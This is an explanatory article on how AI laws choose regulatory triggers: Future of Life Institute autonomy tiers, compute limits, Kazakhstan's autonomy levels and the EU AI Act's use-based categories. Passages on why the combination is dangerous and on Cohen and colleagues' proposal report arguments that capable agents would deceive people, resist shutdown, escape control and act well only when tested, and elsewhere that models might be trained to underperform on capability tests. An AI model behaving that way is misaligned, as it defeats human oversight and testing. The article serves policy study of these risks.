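# What should decide which rules an AI system faces: autonomy compared with use, training compute, developer size and reach

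## What is a regulatory trigger, and what kinds do AI laws use?

A regulatory trigger is a fact about an AI system, an AI model or a company that makes a legal duty apply. It can be the purpose for which a company sells its software, the amount of computation used to train a model, or the company's revenue. Legislators use triggers to sort AI into tiers, which are classes that share the same duties, with heavier duties for higher tiers. The European Union's AI Act, published in 2024 and amended in 2026, sorts AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, as the European Parliament's research service explains in *AI Act – Implementation timeline*. The Act will take full effect in 2028. California and New York have passed narrower laws for the developers of the most advanced models. Legislators and researchers disagree about which trigger works best, and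 the choice matters because it determines who has duties under the law.

AI laws use tiers because AI systems have so little in common. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, listed systems that play games, predict the shapes of proteins, fake videos and diagnose eye disease, and concluded that the law must treat such different risks differently. A rule strict enough for a diagnostic tool would be far too strict for a game-playing system. EU law must also make such distinctions because the Treaty on European Union forbids measures that go further than their objectives require. Tiers also help governments focus their limited expertise, since few of their staff understand the technology. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, want those few to spend their time on the developers that matter most.

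Laws in other fields also use triggers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Rishi Bommasani, Scott Singer and colleagues wrote at the request of the state's governor, gives several examples. US businesses with under $500,000 in yearly revenue are exempt from certain federal recordkeeping rules. Banks with $250 billion or more in assets count as "systemically important", and the Federal Reserve watches them more closely. Such thresholds are always somewhat arbitrary. *Scoping and Definitions Comments* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025), a response to a draft of the California report, compares them to speed limits, which governments set even though nothing special happens to a car between 65 and 66 miles an hour.

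### Trigger, duty and harm

The bank rule has three parts that are easy to confuse. The trigger is the size of the balance sheet, the duty is to submit to closer supervision, and the harm the rule is meant to prevent is a financial collapse. The rule uses assets as its trigger because they are easy to count and the failure of a very large bank tends to hurt everyone else, not because assets are dangerous in themselves.

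California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also separates its triggers from the harm it addresses. The triggers are training compute and, for the heavier duties, company revenue. One of those heavier duties, adopting a safety framework, applies only to large frontier developers, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The harm is what the statute calls "catastrophic risk". A reasonable objection to laws of this kind is that training compute might be a poor indicator of which models could do catastrophic damage, and evidence can settle whether it is. People sometimes object instead that computation never hurt anybody, which is true but confuses the trigger with the harm.

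A law's trigger, the duties it imposes and the harms it addresses can each vary independently. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the same trigger could impose anything from a duty to disclose test results to the regime used for nuclear power plants, with operating licences and continuous inspection. The duty also need not concern the thing that triggers it. A statute might apply to any developer that has trained one sufficiently large model, then regulate how that developer vets its staff for saboteurs or guards its algorithmic secrets. The EU and California both use training compute as a trigger, but their laws address different harms. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found in *Toward a Federal Framework* that the EU's rules address a wider set of harms, including violations of rights and damage to the environment, than any US state law.

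### What a trigger measures

A company trains a model, builds it into a system, and offers the system as a service, which people then use for some purpose. A trigger can attach at any of these stages.

The distinction between a model and a system causes the most confusion. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found no consistent line between the two. They propose one for today's neural networks. A **model** consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the structure of its calculations). A **system** is a model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. For example, ChatGPT was a system that let people type questions to the model GPT-3.5 through a website.

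The distinction between a model and the system built around it has mattered in real cases. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.5. OpenAI restored the service by adding disclosures, which changed the system, though the model may well have kept what it had absorbed from the data. In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. It faulted the developers rather than the underlying model because components of the app had elicited the material. Statutes, like the research papers, do not separate the two terms consistently. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines an "AI system" as a machine-based system, with some degree of autonomy, that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings. The text of SB 53 in the ETO AGORA database (2025)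 uses nearly the same words to define an "artificial intelligence model".

An **AI agent** is a system that plans and takes actions through tools, such as a browser or a code terminal, to reach a goal. If a user asks to book a train trip, an ordinary chatbot describes how to do it, while an agent opens the railway's website, compares departures and buys the ticket. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that an agent does this "with little to no human oversight". EU law has no separate category for agents. The European Commission says an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and counts as a system because it usually has an interface.

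**Autonomy** is how far a system can carry out many-step tasks or take actions without a person directing or approving them. An email assistant that drafts replies for its user to send has little autonomy, and it would have more if it were allowed to send them itself. **Generality** is how wide a range of tasks a system can do, including tasks it was not specifically trained for. A spam filter does one job, while a chatbot can explain a lease, fix a spreadsheet formula and write a birthday poem, so it fits what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls general-purpose AI. A system can have one property without the other. A robot vacuum cleaner is fairly autonomous but not at all general, while a chatbot that only answers questions is general but not autonomous. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced technology, has proposed tiers that depend on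 autonomy, generality and capability together.

The unit of training compute is the **FLOP**, or floating-point operation. Multiplying 2.5 by 1.3 is one FLOP, and training a large model takes so many that people write the total as a power of ten. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens this total to the distance a car has travelled. The total is easy to confuse with operations per second, which measure how fast a chip works and correspond to the car's speed.

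The California report groups possible thresholds into four families: properties of the developer, such as its number of employees; the cost of building the model; properties of the model, such as its score on a hacking test; and impact, such as the number of users. As an example of an impact threshold, it cites the EU's Digital Services Act, which puts the largest online platforms under extra scrutiny. The report classifies training compute as a cost, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan treat it as a property of the model. Both measure compute for a single model, which matters more than how they classify it.

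Who must comply depends on whether the trigger is based on a use, a model or a company. A trigger based on use often places obligations on the business that deploys the AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that such a business can do little about a tendency to deceive that the model acquired in training. A trigger based on a model places obligations on the developer, but someone then has to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. Regulating the company avoids that question but misses a small firm with a dangerous model.

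### What makes a trigger good or bad

The California report proposed three tests for a threshold, and Arnold and Bernardo suggested four more. Schuett had earlier used EU law, US law and good legislative practice to draw up six requirements for legal definitions. The three lists overlap a good deal.

A trigger should track risk, but the closer a measure comes to risk, the harder it is to take. In *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, Bullock and colleagues (2024) describe training compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. They warn that definitions built on a proxy for a proxy tend to become detached from their purpose. Measuring risk directly would avoid this problem, but they judged the science of safety evaluation to be at an early stage.

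A company also has to know that a rule applies to it in time to comply. A developer can estimate training compute when budgeting, but it gets test results only after training and user numbers only after release. The California report points out that a developer can hardly comply with rules on handling training data if it doesn't learn that they apply until the model is already on the market.

Someone outside the company should be able to check whether a trigger has been met. The report warns that letting companies decide for themselves whether a rule covers them can lead to widespread "null compliance", and cites earlier AI policy in New York as an example. It is less clear which triggers outsiders can check. The report says they can rerun a risk evaluation, while verifying training compute may require monitoring the developer's computing resources. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI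 Governance* comes close to the opposite conclusion, because cloud providers already bill by the chip-hour and so have records of compute use, while evaluators have no standard methods and developers are reluctant to let them in. Much of this dispute is about access. An outsider needs either the model or the billing records, and a law that relies on one of them should guarantee access to it.

Companies may also change their behavior to avoid a trigger. Bullock and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A developer might train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities, or spread its research spending across subsidiaries so that none crosses a spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan are not very worried about the use of subsidiaries, because courts have long had ways to disregard such arrangements and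 so few firms work at the frontier that the tactic would be obvious. They worry more about triggers that name dangerous properties directly, because a developer that would face new duties if it found such a property in its own model has a reason not to look for it.

Finally, triggers go out of date. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by how many theoretical operations they could perform per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon became that fast. The Clinton administration had to revise the threshold repeatedly, and eventually the metric itself became obsolete, which left the controls "ineffective at best" for several years, according to Bullock and colleagues. For this reason, the California report recommends that lawmakers be able to replace a metric as well as adjust its value.

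California has written some of these tests into law. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, SB 53 requires the department to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the law's main definitions. The department must consider how early a developer can tell that the law covers it, how simple coverage is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. It must also keep the definitions in step with the technology. The list of factors does not expressly include the two that arguably matter most, which are how closely a definition tracks catastrophic risk and how easily a developer could get around it.

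### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A trigger can be over-inclusive, catching systems that pose little risk, or under-inclusive, missing systems that pose a lot. A single definition can be both. Schuett gives the example of a law that covers machines able to achieve goals in the world. It would catch a program that plays games, which needs no regulation, and would arguably miss a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because that car fails to achieve its goal.

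The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, calls over-inclusion "a compliance tax" on developers whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk, and says it blurs a regime meant to be exceptional. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill on AI in consequential decisions such as hiring. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that, on their reading, a company that advertised a job on social media might have had to write a risk management plan and an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Under-inclusion costs a company nothing, so few companies complain about it. The public bears the risk instead, and may not find out until something has gone wrong.

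Drafters can choose whether a trigger guards against missing dangerous models or against burdening harmless ones. Bullock and colleagues compare two versions of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The May 2024 version covered models above a compute threshold *or* models expected to perform as well as those above it. Coverage would therefore grow as developers learned to get the same performance from less compute, which reduced the risk of missing dangerous models. To avoid burdening harmless models, the final version covered models above the compute threshold *and* above a minimum training cost, so coverage would shrink as computation got cheaper.

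The main triggers in current AI laws and proposals are these:

| Trigger | Unit it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and generality | A system | Future of Life Institute's proposed tiers |
| Use | The use of a system | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
| Training compute | A model | EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier |
| Developer size | A company | California's SB 53, together with training compute |
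| Reach | A service | EU Digital Services Act |

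## How would tiers based on autonomy and generality work, and has any law adopted them?

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) proposes five tiers that depend mainly on what an AI system can do. A regulator would rate the system as strong or weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence. The number of strong ratings would set the tier, from Risk Tier 0 (RT-0) for none to RT-3 for all three. Any system that exceeds a limit on computation would go in RT-4 and be banned, regardless of its ratings. Kazakhstan's AI law, in force since January 2026, sorts systems by autonomy, but it leaves out generality and attaches almost no duties to the levels.

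### Three tests and a count

A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks or take complex real-world actions "without significant human oversight or intervention". Self-driving cars, robots and financial trading bots meet this definition, but image classifiers do not, and neither does GPT-4, the model behind OpenAI's chatbot in 2023. A system has strong generality if it has a wide scope of application, succeeds at tasks it wasn't specifically trained to do, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies, but image generators do not. A system has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at whatever it does best, though a general system must match them across a broad range of tasks. GPT-4 doesn't meet that broader requirement, but OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 does.

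The institute gives three examples. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, beats any human at its one task but is neither autonomous nor general, so it scores one. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, also scores one, because it would attempt almost any task but did many of them badly. The o3 model is both general and expert, so it scores two. The institute mentions other systems under individual tests without giving them a tier, and some of these are harder to place.

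| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Weak | Weak | Strong | RT-1 |
| GPT-3 | Weak | Strong | Weak | RT-1 |
| o3 | Weak | Strong | Strong | RT-2 |
| MuZero | Not stated | Strong | Strong | RT-2 or RT-3 |
| Trading bot | Strong | Presumably weak | Depends on its skill | RT-1 or RT-2 |
| Self-driving car | Strong | Weak | Depends on its skill | RT-1 or RT-2 |

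MuZero is a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and Atari video games without knowing the rules in advance. The institute calls it general and intelligent but does not say whether it is autonomous. Playing Go looks like a many-step task, since a game can last a couple of hundred moves and MuZero makes all of its own without help. If it counts as one, MuZero scores three, and DeepMind would have to prove mathematically that it will never resist being turned off, a requirement nobody can have intended for a program that plays board games.

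The trading bot and the self-driving car both pass the autonomy test, and they also pass the intelligence test once they perform as well as a human expert. A car would therefore move from RT-1 to RT-2, and face heavier duties, once it drove well enough. Competence is a large part of what makes a narrow machine safe, so counting the tests passed can place heavier duties on safer machines.

### What each tier would require

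Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, published a revised version of the tiers in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, a March 2025 essay that argues against building AGI. The revision keeps the three tests, the count and the duties that apply before training. It mainly changes the definition of autonomy and what a developer must show before release.

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before release, Future of Life Institute | Before release, Keep the Future Human |
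|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | No strong property | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | One strong property | Nothing | Government safety audit | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Two strong properties | Registration | Government approval of a numerical limit on the risk of major harm | Safety case for such a limit, plus independent audits |
| RT-3 | All three | Government approval of a safety and security plan | Formal verification of safety properties | Safety case for a limit on risk and for those properties |
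| RT-4 | Over 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP per second in operation | Ban | Ban | Ban |

The country with jurisdiction over the developer oversees the duties before training. The duties before release apply wherever people can use the system, so a company with a worldwide product would need approval from many governments. An RT-1 audit includes red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave, with and without access to its internals. The institute models RT-2 on nuclear power regulation, and says that US regulators allow a plant only if experts approve a study putting the yearly risk of a meltdown below one in a million.

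RT-3 works like a licence, and the institute's version requires formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. The specification would cover cybersecurity, controllability, resistance to malicious use and a kill switch that nobody can remove. Engineers can verify fairly short programs with simple properties, but a neural network with billions of parameters is much harder to verify, and "robustness to malicious use" is hard to write as a theorem. The institute answers that AI systems may soon write ordinary code that does the same work as a neural network and comes with a proof. Until that happens, the RT-3 requirement amounts to a ban on AGI made from neural networks.

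Aguirre replaces the proof with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The developer must still show that the kill switch and other protections work, and must also show "alignment with human values". A safety case can rest on tests and statistics, so a neural network could in principle qualify. Aguirre would also make developers of systems with all three properties strictly liable, so they would pay for harm even if nobody proved them at fault.

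The other change is that Aguirre's version also counts a system as strongly autonomous if it "can easily be made to" act without significant oversight. An AI agent is often an ordinary model with some software around it. The o3 model is not autonomous when it answers questions in a chat window, but it may well be when it has a browser and a program that keeps prompting it for the next step. Under the institute's wording, whoever adds those parts creates the RT-3 system, whereas under Aguirre's, the model's developer may have had an RT-3 system from the start and can't avoid the duties by leaving customers to add them.

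That closes a loophole, but the tier now depends on what other people could do with a model, and Aguirre gives no measure of "easily". Aguirre still lists GPT-4 as lacking strong autonomy, although hobbyists were already building agents from it in 2023. This is presumably because those agents seldom finished a long task.

Both versions also have a timing problem, because RT-2 and RT-3 impose duties before training but the count depends on how well the finished system performs. A developer would have to predict before training whether a model will reach expert level across a broad range of tasks. If the prediction is too low, the developer will have trained an RT-3 system without approval.

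### Why the top tier is a limit on computation

The count stops at three, so it can't identify anything beyond AGI. RT-4 is meant to stop superintelligence, AI far more capable than human experts, so it needs another measure. RT-4 is also a ban, which needs a clearer line than an audit does. Rival governments would have to check that nobody was cheating, and they are unlikely to agree on whether a given system is AGI. Computation is easier to measure, and very large amounts of it require specialised chips that only a few companies make.

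The limit on training is 10^27 FLOP, which was more than any developer had used when the two proposals appeared. The limit on inference, the computation a model does when people run it after training, is 10^20 FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip at the time, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, so it would take roughly 100,000 H100s to reach this limit. A cluster that fast would reach the training limit in under four months.

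RT-4 seems to cover any model that exceeds either limit, even if the model is not in RT-3. The wording in Aguirre's table, "also exceeds", might suggest that a model must first be in RT-3. But under the enforcement plan in Keep the Future Human, the US government would begin by asking companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP, whatever kind of model it was for. The ban would therefore also cover a huge model that can only forecast the weather.

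Aguirre's accounting rules are meant to prevent evasion. For any output, a developer would trace every earlier computation that could have changed it and add them up. If a company trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, the small model's total includes the computation that produced the large one. The inference limit uses the same tracing. A thousand agents that pass their results to one another would therefore count as one large system, but a million separate conversations would not, because no user's answer depends on another's.

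An international agency could lower the limits to account for better algorithms, or raise them if developers could guarantee safety. The limits would last only until governments agreed to lift them. Neither raising nor lifting the limits would depend on a system's autonomy, so a model above the limit would stay banned even if it could only answer questions.

### Why the combination is supposed to be dangerous

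The institute argues that only humans currently have all three properties to a high degree. A machine that had them could do the full range of things a person can, but it could also run faster, remember more and copy itself. It could deceive people, form long-term plans and pursue goals, which the institute thinks would by default include keeping itself running and acquiring resources. A machine that lacks any one of the properties is more limited. People can outwit a weak system, a narrow one can't work outside its field, and a passive one depends on somebody to act on its answers.

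This is a reasonable account of how people might lose control of an AI system, but it explains much less about misuse. An expert chatbot could tell a terrorist how to grow a dangerous virus without having any autonomy, because the terrorist would carry out the steps. A specialised model that designs viruses wouldn't need generality either. It would score one, like AlphaFold, and the institute would let a developer train it without telling anybody.

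The argument also supports the top tier better than the lower ones. If danger comes from the combination, a system that lacks any one of the properties should be much safer than one that has all of them, and whether it has one or two matters less. But the tiers rise one step with each added property. Aguirre's liability rules follow the argument more closely, because a developer can escape strict liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive, and any one of these can be enough.

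The count puts o3 and an expert self-driving car in RT-2 with the same duties, and would also put a general and autonomous assistant that makes constant mistakes there. This could be defended on the grounds that a system with two strong properties is only one property away from RT-3, so regulators should already be watching it. That argument is convincing for o3, since adding autonomy may take only some extra software, but not for the car, which would need generality and is nowhere near having it. Equal weights make sense only if the properties are about equally hard to add and about equally dangerous once added, and neither document gives evidence that they are.

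Treating each property as a yes or a no causes further problems. Consider an expert, general-purpose assistant that drafts emails, invoices and orders for someone to approve. It scores two. If its owner lets it send them without approval, it may score three, and the duties rise from registration and a limit on risk to advance approval and a mathematical proof. The tests use words like "significant", "wide" and "many-step" without numbers, so the developer and the regulator could disagree in good faith about whether the score had changed. A developer could also add a button that a person must press every so often and argue that the oversight is significant. Scales with five levels of autonomy exist and would make the steps smaller, but someone would still have to define where each level begins.

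The count leaves out what people use a system for. A crude program that ranks job applicants, with a manager making the final choice, could be weak in all three properties and so have no duties at all. It might still deny thousands of people a fair chance at a job because its judgment is poor, and that same weakness keeps it in RT-0. Aguirre makes the duties in RT-1 depend partly on use, but a system has to be strong in at least one of the properties to reach that tier.

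### A narrower rule for agents that plan

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* ten months before the institute's tiers, proposed a simpler rule. It would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", meaning systems that can plan over long periods far more effectively than people, and would strictly control the resources needed to build them. Its trigger resembles the institute's because both concern what a system can do by itself, but it uses no count and no graduated duties.

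Cohen and colleagues argue that an agent with a long-term goal is more likely to achieve it if nobody can interrupt, so it has a reason to deceive people and escape their control. It has the same reason to behave well whenever it might be under test. A safe agent and a dangerous one could then get identical test results, so they conclude that testing is unlikely to reveal the danger. They write in their abstract that regulation should prepare for AI systems "that cannot be safely tested".

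If they are right, Aguirre's change to RT-3 looks worse, because a safety case that relies on tests has this weakness, which a mathematical proof would avoid. The institute's demand for formal verification may be impractical, but it addresses the right problem. Cohen and colleagues avoid choosing between tests and proof by refusing approval altogether.

They still need a way to tell which planning agents are capable enough to ban, and they can't use the tests they have just rejected. They propose that regulators treat a system as "dangerously capable" if its developer trained it with enough resources that it might have the dangerous abilities, but they do not say how much is enough. Computation therefore decides who faces the ban, as it does in RT-4, although the reason for the ban is what an agent might do on its own.

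Osogami, a researcher at IBM, objects to that solution in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025). Osogami shares the worry about planning agents but points out that much of their ability comes from computation they do while running, such as searching through many possible plans, which training compute doesn't include. Osogami argues that a limit on inference compute would not be enough either, because different people can run copies of the same agent at once, and an agent can store the results of one run and use them in another. Aguirre's tracing rule would in theory count the stored results, but somebody would have to record where each one came from.

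Osogami would instead limit how many actions in a row an agent may take without a person. If experience showed that any sequence of up to 99 actions carries very little risk, the regulator could allow 100, and then 101 if those also proved very safe. This limit measures autonomy directly and works no matter how a developer built the agent. It assumes that each action is harmless on its own, because developers can find and remove the harmful ones. It also depends on what counts as one action. A hundred web searches are less worrying than three bank transfers, and a developer could bundle several steps into a single command to stay under the limit.

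### Kazakhstan's three levels of autonomy

The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) became law on 17 November 2025 and took effect two months later. Article 17 sorts AI systems in three separate ways: by risk, by autonomy, and by whether they are open (free to use and modify), closed, or local (cut off from public networks). Its first paragraph creates three risk classes, which depend on how much damage would follow if the system broke down or stopped. The owner or holder chooses the class. The second paragraph creates three levels of autonomy:

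- A low-autonomy system produces recommendations, forecasts or options, and a person always makes the final choice.
- A medium-autonomy system makes decisions, but a person can still correct or cancel them.
- A high-autonomy system makes decisions that no person can correct or cancel, either because its design rules this out or because it is technically impossible.

Kazakhstan's levels depend on whether a person could step in, even if nobody ever does, while the Future of Life Institute's test depends on whether a system acts without much oversight. An agent that runs a company's servers for a week unsupervised would count as strongly autonomous under the institute's test but as medium in Kazakhstan, provided an engineer could undo its changes. The medium level would also include a program that files expense claims and lets the accountant reverse them. The line between medium and high is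 sometimes unclear, because the statute doesn't specify whether the power to correct a decision has to last after the decision takes effect. For example, the owner of a trading bot can switch it off but usually can't take back a completed trade.

The levels of autonomy have very little legal effect. The statute attaches no duty to low or medium autonomy, and for high autonomy it provides only that the laws of Kazakhstan will set the rules for creating and operating such systems. Its duties either apply to every system or depend on the system's risk. All owners must manage risks, protect their systems from failure and unauthorised access, and support users. The amount of documentation depends on the system's effect on safety, rights and public order. High-risk systems that form part of critical infrastructure must meet the same information security requirements as state systems. The statute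 specifies who assigns a system's risk class, but not who assigns its level of autonomy.

The penalties do not depend on autonomy either. The accounting firm EY (2025) describes new administrative offences for owners who fail to tell users about misleading synthetic content and for owners who manage high-risk systems badly.

It is unclear whether Kazakhstan has passed any of the rules on high autonomy that Article 17 anticipates. *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan* (Khamidullina and Greshnikov, 2026), which is current to 23 June 2026, describes the autonomy levels without connecting any duty to them. The two lawyers add that the Civil Code has no special provisions on damage caused by AI acting autonomously, so courts will probably have to apply the general rules on harm. Those rules normally require a victim to prove fault, which the lawyers consider virtually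 impossible when the harm comes from complex machine learning.

Some related rules apply to particular kinds of automated decision, whatever the system's level under Article 17. Khamidullina and Greshnikov mention a ban on automated processing of personal data that changes someone's legal rights without their explicit consent. According to a commentary on Mondaq, Kazakhstan's Digital Code requires a human to make the final decision in disputes over smart contracts, which are agreements that software carries out automatically.

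The general duty in Article 8 may still cause difficulty for a high-autonomy system. It requires owners, holders and users, each according to their role, to keep continuous control of an AI system throughout its life. It is hard to see how anyone could control a system whose decisions they cannot correct. An owner might answer that being able to switch the system off is enough control, even if past decisions stand. The statute doesn't settle the question, so Article 8 could limit high autonomy significantly or hardly at all.

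### The ban that parliament dropped

Kazakhstan nearly adopted a much stronger rule. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Introduces AI Regulation Bill to Ensure Human Oversight* (2025) reported in March 2025 that members of the Mazhilis, the lower house of parliament, wanted a complete ban on systems "that make decisions without human intervention". Read literally, the ban would have covered even simple automated tools such as spam filters.

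A bill in the Parliament of Kazakhstan, *Жасанды интеллект туралы* ("On Artificial Intelligence"), divided AI systems into assistants, semi-autonomous systems and fully autonomous ones. A semi-autonomous system could make decisions automatically within limits set by its owner or user, as long as that person could intervene. The bill banned only creating and releasing fully autonomous systems, which it defined as those that decide regardless of preset limits and escape their owner's control. Few companies would set out to build such a system, and one that built it by accident might not find out until after release.

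By September 2025, the bill no longer included the first version's ban on highly autonomous systems. The Mazhilis' *Об искусственном интеллекте* (2025), a Russian text of the bill from that month, sets out low, medium and high levels of autonomy and leaves the regulation of highly autonomous systems to other laws. The final statute does the same. When it took effect, the country's AI ministry said the levels ran from systems with human involvement "to fully autonomous solutions", as quoted in Tengrinews' *New law comes into force in Kazakhstan*.

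### Does a recommendation feed have low autonomy?

There is already disagreement about how the levels apply to online shops and news sites. *Digital Compliance 2026*, by the law firm GRATA International, argues that a shop's feed of suggested products makes decisions autonomously, because its job is to choose what to display, and it does so in milliseconds with no employee checking each choice. A shop might say that the feed has low autonomy because it only recommends products and the customer decides what to buy. The firm calls this a fundamental legal error because, in its reading, the "human" in the definition of low autonomy is somebody working for the system's owner, not the customer.

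The firm is right that the answer depends on whether the decision that counts is the purchase, which the customer makes, or the selection of products, which the software makes. But the statute's wording gives the shop a better case than the firm allows. Article 17(2) expressly includes systems that produce recommendations, and it requires only that "a person" make the final choice, without saying that the person must work for the owner. The earlier bill was more explicit, defining an assistant as a system that helps the user and leaves final decisions to the user alone. Parliament later replaced "user" with "person". That might have been a deliberate move towards the firm's reading, but the new word is broader and still seems to include customers.

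The dispute matters less than it appears to, because the bans in Article 17(3) of Kazakhstan's statute apply at every level of autonomy. The article bans any AI system with certain capabilities, including manipulation that distorts people's behaviour, exploitation of their vulnerabilities, and detection of their emotions without consent. GRATA International explains that shops feel safe with a low-autonomy label because the bans are "primarily aimed at high-autonomy systems", but the statute contains no such limit. A feed that manipulates shoppers in the way the article describes is therefore illegal at any level of autonomy. A feed that does not manipulate them this way has the same duties at the low and medium levels, and it is unlikely to reach the high level while the shop can still remove a product from it.

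## How does the EU AI Act sort AI by use?

Under the Future of Life Institute's tiers, a crude program that ranks job applicants might have no duties at all. The EU AI Act treats the same program as high-risk, because it sorts AI systems mainly by what they are for. It has four categories:

| Category | What puts a system there | Main consequence | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | One of nine practices, such as social scoring | Ban | 2 February 2025, or 2 December 2026 for the newest |
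| High-risk | A safety role in a regulated product, or a use on a list | Requirements before and after sale | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for products |
| Transparency duties | Contact with people, or generated content | Disclosure and marking | 2 August 2026 |
| Everything else | None of the above | Almost nothing | Not applicable |

The categories can overlap. A chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk, and its provider (the company that puts it on the market) must also make sure applicants know they are talking to a machine. General-purpose models have separate rules that depend on training compute.

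The European Commission counts nine prohibited practices. Eight have been illegal since February 2025, though several have exceptions:

- harmful manipulation
- exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime
- scraping the internet or CCTV for faces to build recognition databases
- reading emotions at work or in schools
- using biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics
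- identifying people remotely and in real time in public places for law enforcement

The ninth ban covers AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament and Council added it in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. A provider breaks the ban if the system's purpose is to make such material, or if the material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A general image generator could therefore be illegal even if its terms of service forbid such pictures.

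The transparency duties are meant to help people recognise when they are dealing with AI, as Piñeiro reported in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (2026). Providers whose systems generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output as artificial. Providers with systems already on the market in August 2026 had until 2 December to comply.

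The remaining systems face almost no obligations under the Act, and the European Parliament's research service labels them "not regulated". Their providers must still support AI literacy among their staff, as must deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use AI in their work.

### Why the intended purpose matters so much

A system's **intended purpose** is the use its provider means it for, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, advertisements, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. The Act relies on intended purpose because a provider has to meet the high-risk requirements before it sells the system, so it needs to know which rules apply before anyone has used it.

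The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, gives examples of how a system's purpose affects its classification. A tool that compares CVs with job descriptions to rank applicants for a recruiter is high-risk, but one that makes the same comparison to rank vacancies for a jobseeker is not, even though both could run on identical software. The difference is that the jobseeker controls the second tool and the employer never sees its results.

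A provider writes the description of its system's intended purpose, so it might try to avoid the high-risk category by leaving high-risk uses out. The European Commission would therefore look at all of the provider's materials together. A clause in the terms of service that rules out hiring does not keep a product out of the category if the advertisements show recruiters using it. If a provider markets a general-purpose system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, which can make it high-risk.

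The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. According to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. It does not appear to have adopted one by early December.

### Safety components of regulated products

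Article 6(1) makes an AI system high-risk if it meets three conditions:

1. One of the product safety laws in Annex I covers the product. These laws apply to lifts, toys, gas appliances and medical devices, among other things.
2. The AI system is a safety component of the product, or is itself the product.
3. The safety law requires a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks that the product meets the rules.

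A safety component is a part that exists to prevent or reduce danger, or one whose failure would endanger people or property. In the European Commission's example, AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently is meant to save energy, but it is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. AI that only fits the heating schedule to a family's habits is not a safety component, since the worst result of a fault is discomfort or a higher bill. Intended purpose matters less here than elsewhere in the Act, because a part whose failure would endanger people or property qualifies whatever purpose the provider states.

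A product can meet the third condition without undergoing an independent check. Some safety laws let a manufacturer skip the check if it follows official technical standards. The AI system remains high-risk even then, because the condition is meant to identify products that legislators considered risky enough to need extra scrutiny.

The European Parliament and Council tried to clarify the boundaries in 2026, after the Commission published its draft. The definition of a safety component now expressly excludes AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or other functions unrelated to safety, unless its failure would endanger health and safety, so the gas appliance would probably still qualify. A product that needs an independent check only because of issues such as radio interference no longer meets the third condition.

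The amendment also moved machinery, such as factory robots, into Section B of Annex I, which already included cars and aircraft. AI in Section B products can still be high-risk, but most of the Act does not apply to it directly. The laws for each sector have to impose matching requirements instead. For machinery, the Commission must write requirements that apply by 2 August 2028.

### Uses on the list

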